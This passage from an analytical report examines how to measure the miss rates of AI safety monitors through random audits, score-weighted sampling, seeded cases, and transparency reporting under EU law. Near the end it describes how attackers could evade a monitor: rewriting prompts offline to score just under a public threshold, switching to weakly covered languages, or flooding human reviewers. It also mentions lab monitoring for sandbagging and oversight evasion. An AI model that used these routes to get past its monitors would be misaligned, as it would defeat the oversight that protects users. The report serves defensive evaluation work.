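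User complaints do little to fill this gap. Someone who asked for ransomware and received it has no reason to report the exchange. Users do appeal blocks, but appeals are a skewed sample. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. This is the error rate for appealed decisions only. If users appealed half of A's 100 wrong blocks and a tenth of its 500 correct ones, the operator would reverse half of all appeals, although only 17% of the blocks were wrong.

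### Random audits

The most direct way to find misses is to have people label a random sample of released exchanges. A sample of 10,000 of A's releases would contain an average of 10,000 × 100 / 979,020 = 1.02 harmful exchanges, and 36% of such samples would contain none.

Even if an audit finds no harmful exchanges, the monitor may have missed many. If a share q of releases is harmful, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains no harmful ones is (1 − q)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.03%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. When an audit finds none, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases read. Across all of A's releases, 0.03% is about 294 harmful exchanges a day, nearly three times the true 100. Since A flags another 900 a day, the audit is compatible with a miss rate of up to 25%. An audit that finds one harmful exchange gives an estimate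 of 98 a day, close to the true number, but its upper bound is 464.

Better precision is expensive. To estimate the number of misses to within about 40%, auditors would have to find around 25 harmful exchanges, which means reading about 245,000 releases. At $2 a review, that costs $490,000. Even 10,000 readings cost $20,000 and take 500 hours, and doing them daily would increase A's review queue by half. An operator can spread the readings over several months, but the estimate is then an average over a period in which the traffic may have changed.

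If auditors wrongly label 1% of benign exchanges as harmful, they will report about 100 harmful exchanges in the sample when only one is real. Someone should therefore check every positive label again. Missed harm is harder to correct. If auditors catch only 90% of harmful exchanges, the upper bound rises from 294 to about 326.

The audit should also include exchanges that reviewers have cleared. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly block 1% of benign ones, they clear 19,820 of A's exchanges a day, 40 of them harmful. About one in 500 cleared exchanges is therefore harmful, compared with one in 9,790 of A's own releases. Rereading 1,000 cleared exchanges would find two harmful ones on average, twice as many as auditing 10,000 releases.

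### Sampling by score

An operator can find more misses for the same money by reading more of the exchanges that scored just below the release threshold. Suppose again that A and B are the same monitor at two settings. The 179,825 exchanges that A releases and B escalates then have the highest scores among A's releases, and they include 95 of A's 100 misses. The other 799,195 releases include only five.

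Suppose the operator reads 7,000 exchanges from the upper band and 3,000 from the lower one. The audit will find 3.7 harmful exchanges on average, compared with one in a purely random audit. To estimate the total, the operator weights each find by the number of releases it represents:

estimated misses = Σ (releases in band / exchanges read in band) × harmful exchanges found in band.

Each miss found in the upper band counts as 25.7 misses, and each one found in the lower band counts as 266. An audit that finds four misses in the upper band and none in the lower band therefore gives an estimate of 103 misses a day. The standard error is about 61 misses a day, compared with 99 for the random audit.

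However, the audit is less informative about confident misses. Finding no harmful exchanges among 3,000 low-scoring ones leaves an upper bound of 0.1%, or about 800 harmful exchanges in that band alone. This is much worse than the bound from the random audit.

Suppose a new attack adds 100 harmful exchanges a day that A scores close to zero, as Prompt Guard 2 did with many of the attacks it missed. A random audit of 10,000 releases has a 66% chance of including at least one harmful exchange from the lower band, compared with 33% for the weighted audit. An audit of only the upper band would have no chance, and weighting could not correct for this because it requires every release to have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

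One remedy is to use a different model's scores to choose which exchanges people review. OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations, and they found some problems that users apparently could not perceive. An operator could run a judge on A's releases, then ask people to read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because the judge and A may make the same mistakes.

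### Seeded cases

An operator can also insert known harmful exchanges into the traffic and record what happens to each one. If 500 such seeds resemble real harmful traffic, A will release about 50, block 250 and escalate 200. Reviewers will clear about 20 of the escalated seeds, so about 70 of the 500 will get through. This gives a system miss rate of 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17%. Reviewers catch 90% of the seeds they see, with an interval of roughly 85% to 94%. A random audit would need hundreds of thousands of readings to be as precise.

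Seeds only measure performance on harm that resembles them. A may have trained on seeds copied from public benchmarks, and reviewers may learn to recognise the style of seeds that staff write by hand. Adding 200 seeds to one day's queue would also raise its harmful share from 2.0% to 2.9%. Reviewers tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the test could overstate how well they normally perform. Spreading the seeds over several weeks reduces this problem. The operator should send the seeds from test accounts so that no real user receives a harmful reply.

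Seeds alone cannot measure the base rate, but they can help estimate it. If A and its reviewers stop 860 harmful exchanges a day and 14% of seeds get through, the estimated total is 860 / 0.86 = 1,000 a day. Random audits can check this estimate. If they repeatedly find several harmful exchanges per 10,000 releases, real harm is probably harder to detect than the seeds.

### A complete report for monitor A

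A report should start with the counts for each class and outcome, because readers can calculate most other measures from them and apply their own losses. It should also explain how the operator chose the thresholds and confirm that they did not use the test results to do so.

The table below fills in a report for A. It requires a few more invented details:

- The thresholds are 0.3 and 0.9.
- A separate test of 1,200 independent harmful exchanges found 120 misses.
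- The system refuses any escalated exchange that nobody can review in time.
- Of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, 200 are in languages other than English. A releases 40 of these and 60 of the other 800.

| Field | Monitor A |
|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000,000 exchanges on the service in one day |
| Base rate | 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful exchanges under the written policy, estimated from seeds and review counts |
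| Unit | One exchange; if interruptions were independent, A would interrupt 18% of benign ten-exchange conversations |
| Thresholds | Release below 0.3, block from 0.9; chosen on last month's labelled exchanges and fixed before testing |
| Released | 100 harmful, 978,920 benign |
| Blocked | 500 harmful, 100 benign |
| Escalated | 400 harmful, 19,980 benign |
| Coverage | 98.0% overall, 60% of harmful exchanges, 98% of benign ones |
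| Selective risk | 0.02% overall; one release in 9,790 and one block in six are wrong |
| Miss rate | Monitor alone 10% (interval 8% to 12%); whole system 14% (11% to 17%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0.03% blocked by A or a reviewer; 2.0% blocked or escalated by A |
| Reviewer accuracy | Catch 90% of harmful exchanges (85% to 94%); wrongly block 1% of benign ones |
| Queue load | 849 exchanges an hour, three minutes each, 49 posts |
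| Delay | 22% wait, for 28 seconds on average; nearly seven hours after a week with 20% more traffic |
| Default without a reviewer | Refuse |
| Guarantee | With 95% confidence, A alone releases at most 12% of harmful exchanges like the 1,200 in its test; void if the traffic or monitor changes |
| Audit of releases | 10,000 read at random, one harmful; at most 464 misses a day with 95% confidence |
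| Subgroups | Miss rate of A alone: 7.5% in English, 20% in other languages |

The audit row is useful even though the miss rate has a much narrower interval, because the audit covers whatever users actually sent, while the miss rate comes from known harmful examples. If the two disagree, readers should trust the narrower interval less.

Gao, whose audit found that probes with good rankings could make poor alarms, requires an evaluator to specify eight things about a monitor:

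- **Target:** what the monitor is supposed to predict.
- **Observability:** what information a competing monitor could use at the same moment.
- **Identity:** what counts as the same case, so that copies don't appear in both training and test data.
- **Timing:** when the monitor reads the case relative to the action.
- **Unit:** whether an alarm counts against a message, a task or a whole session.
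- **Comparator:** which simpler monitor it has to beat.
- **Calibration:** which cases and which rule set the threshold.
- **Cost:** computing, review work and losses from intervening.

Target, unit, calibration and cost correspond roughly to entries in A's report. Adding timing, identity and a comparator would improve it. Timing would show that A reads each reply before the user does. Identity matters because duplicates are easy to overlook. In one dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data. A comparator would show whether a cheaper monitor could do the same job. Observability is mostly relevant to probes, which read activations that a text-based monitor cannot see.

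Gao's contract has no separate fields for base rate, coverage or reviewers' accuracy. It is meant only to determine the strongest claim the evidence supports. The weakest claim is that a model's activations contain useful information. A stronger one is that a probe improves on a particular alternative, and the strongest is that the probe's alarms work as a policy at a fixed threshold. None of Gao's four test settings supported this last claim. Gao also did not measure review work or the losses from blocking, so even that audit leaves part of the cost field empty.

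### Platforms' reports under European law

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation and the number of human moderators. The templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) require three error measures "for automatically removed content": accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violating content that the system removed). Recall cannot be calculated from removed content alone, because its denominator includes violating content that stayed online.

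The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. If a platform calculated accuracy, precision P and recall R on the same cases, the three figures determine what share of those cases violated the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − R + R × (1 − P) / P).

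The bottom of the fraction is the number of errors per violating case, counting both misses and wrong removals. Applying the formula to five platforms gives very different shares:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| YouTube, without adverts | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
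| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The platforms evidently measured different things. On YouTube's figures, a program that removed nothing would also be right 98.92% of the time. The recall is so low that YouTube may have used an unusual denominator, especially since it reported 99.96% for adverts.

Snapchat's figures cannot all come from the same set of cases. A system with the reported precision and recall would make about 11 errors for every 95 correct removals, so its accuracy would be at least 90%. The reported values may be averages over different sets.

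TikTok's figures imply that almost everything in its denominator was violating. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that software acted on without prior human review. If TikTok counted only violating content it had found, the figure leaves out violating content that both its software and its staff missed. A's recall calculated this way would be 500 / (500 + 360) = 58%, although A blocks only 50% of harmful exchanges.

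For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% and 27.8 million removals. The rate fell to 91.8% in the new format, which may reflect a different definition more than worse moderation.

The templates also include a field for the number of measures, such as removals, that software took alone. For A, this would be 600 of 1,160 blocks, or 52%. But A's coverage is 98%, because it also released 979,020 exchanges by itself. The templates have no field for automatic releases, so readers can't calculate coverage from a completed template.

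Platforms also disagree on what counts as automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in these reports, but marked none of their 237 million entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions as fully automated. Comparing reports with the database is a useful check. YouTube reported taking about 30 million measures against users' content on its own initiative, while the database contains about 170,000.

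The templates require platforms to report the number of moderators, in full-time equivalents, for each language. Platforms do not have to report how many cases software sends to those moderators or how long a review takes, so readers cannot work out the load on the queue. Platforms must report the median time to act on users' notices, but they may leave out notices on which they decided not to act. Reporting the accuracy of human reviewers is optional.

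Reporting by subgroup is also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram gave error rates for all 24 official EU languages, while X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Platforms must also publish a measure of exposure, which is closer to what a safety report should include. This could be, for example, the percentage of all views that went to illegal or rule-breaking content. If a platform estimates this by labelling a random sample of views, the estimate includes content that its software and reviewers missed. AI companies could publish the same measure for released exchanges.

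### Laboratories' disclosures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports incidents, all aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It adds that monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), malicious actions or evasion of oversight. The 0.01% figure counts only incidents that the monitoring detected, so a reader would need the monitor's miss rate on such behaviour to estimate the true incident rate. A monitor that catches half of all incidents would report half the true rate. A finding of zero also means little without the number of completions and the chance of detecting an incident.

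Comparisons in words are harder to use than numbers. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. This helps a customer choose between models, but the customer also needs a rate and its denominator to estimate how many legitimate requests a model will refuse. Anthropic has been more precise about its monitor for coding agents, reporting error rates at each stage and the number of test actions used to calculate them.

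Reports can also be unclear about which part of a system was tested. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected a risk report to state that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system (Anthropic, 2026). A component's miss rate can be very different from the system's, as with A and its reviewers.

OpenAI's page on misalignment monitoring specifies which requests the monitor reads but gives no error rates, alert counts or thresholds. Customers can receive alerts about their own agents, but OpenAI warns that these are not a complete audit history. An alert that marks a request as paused means the system registered a block, which doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. Customers who want a miss rate for their own agents would therefore have to run seeded tests and keep their own records.

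### Publishing thresholds without helping attackers

Operators have more reason to keep thresholds secret when attackers can calculate the monitor's scores. If the monitor is a public model such as Llama Guard, an attacker who knows the threshold can rewrite a prompt offline until it scores just below the threshold, then send it once. If only the operator can calculate scores, knowing that the threshold is 0.3 is of little use to an attacker.

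The argument is weaker for overall error rates, because attackers can measure those themselves. Someone who sends 100 harmful requests to A's service and counts the successes can estimate its miss rate to within about seven percentage points. Secrecy mainly keeps the rate from users, customers and outside researchers.

Some parts of the report are more sensitive than the threshold. An attacker who reads that A misses 7.5% of harmful exchanges in English and 20% in other languages will switch languages. The staffing figures show that reviewers in the 49 posts can handle only about 3,140 more cases a day than A normally escalates, so an attacker could overload them by sending slightly more borderline requests than that. But people who use the service in those other languages have a legitimate interest in knowing that it protects them less well. An operator could publish the size of the gap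 immediately and name the worst languages once it has fixed the problem.

If the thresholds are secret, an operator could change them after publishing the results. If A's operator adopted B's thresholds, every error rate in the report would be out of date. Gao's procedure guards against this by recording a cryptographic hash of the file containing the thresholds before the test. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Trujillo and colleagues suggest the same protection for platforms' reports. An operator could publish the hash and show the thresholds only to an auditor, who can confirm that they match. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise an attacker could hash every plausible pair of thresholds until one matched.

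European rules already allow different levels of disclosure. The Digital Services Act templates require platforms only to describe in words the parameters they set for automated moderation. The published version of Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) is marked non-confidential. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, 2026, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to help evaluate general-purpose AI models, with protection for confidential information.

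A's operator could do the same by publishing all the counts and error rates, the date it fixed the thresholds, and a hash of the thresholds. It would also give an auditor the thresholds themselves, the error rates for each language, and the review team's capacity at each hour of the day.
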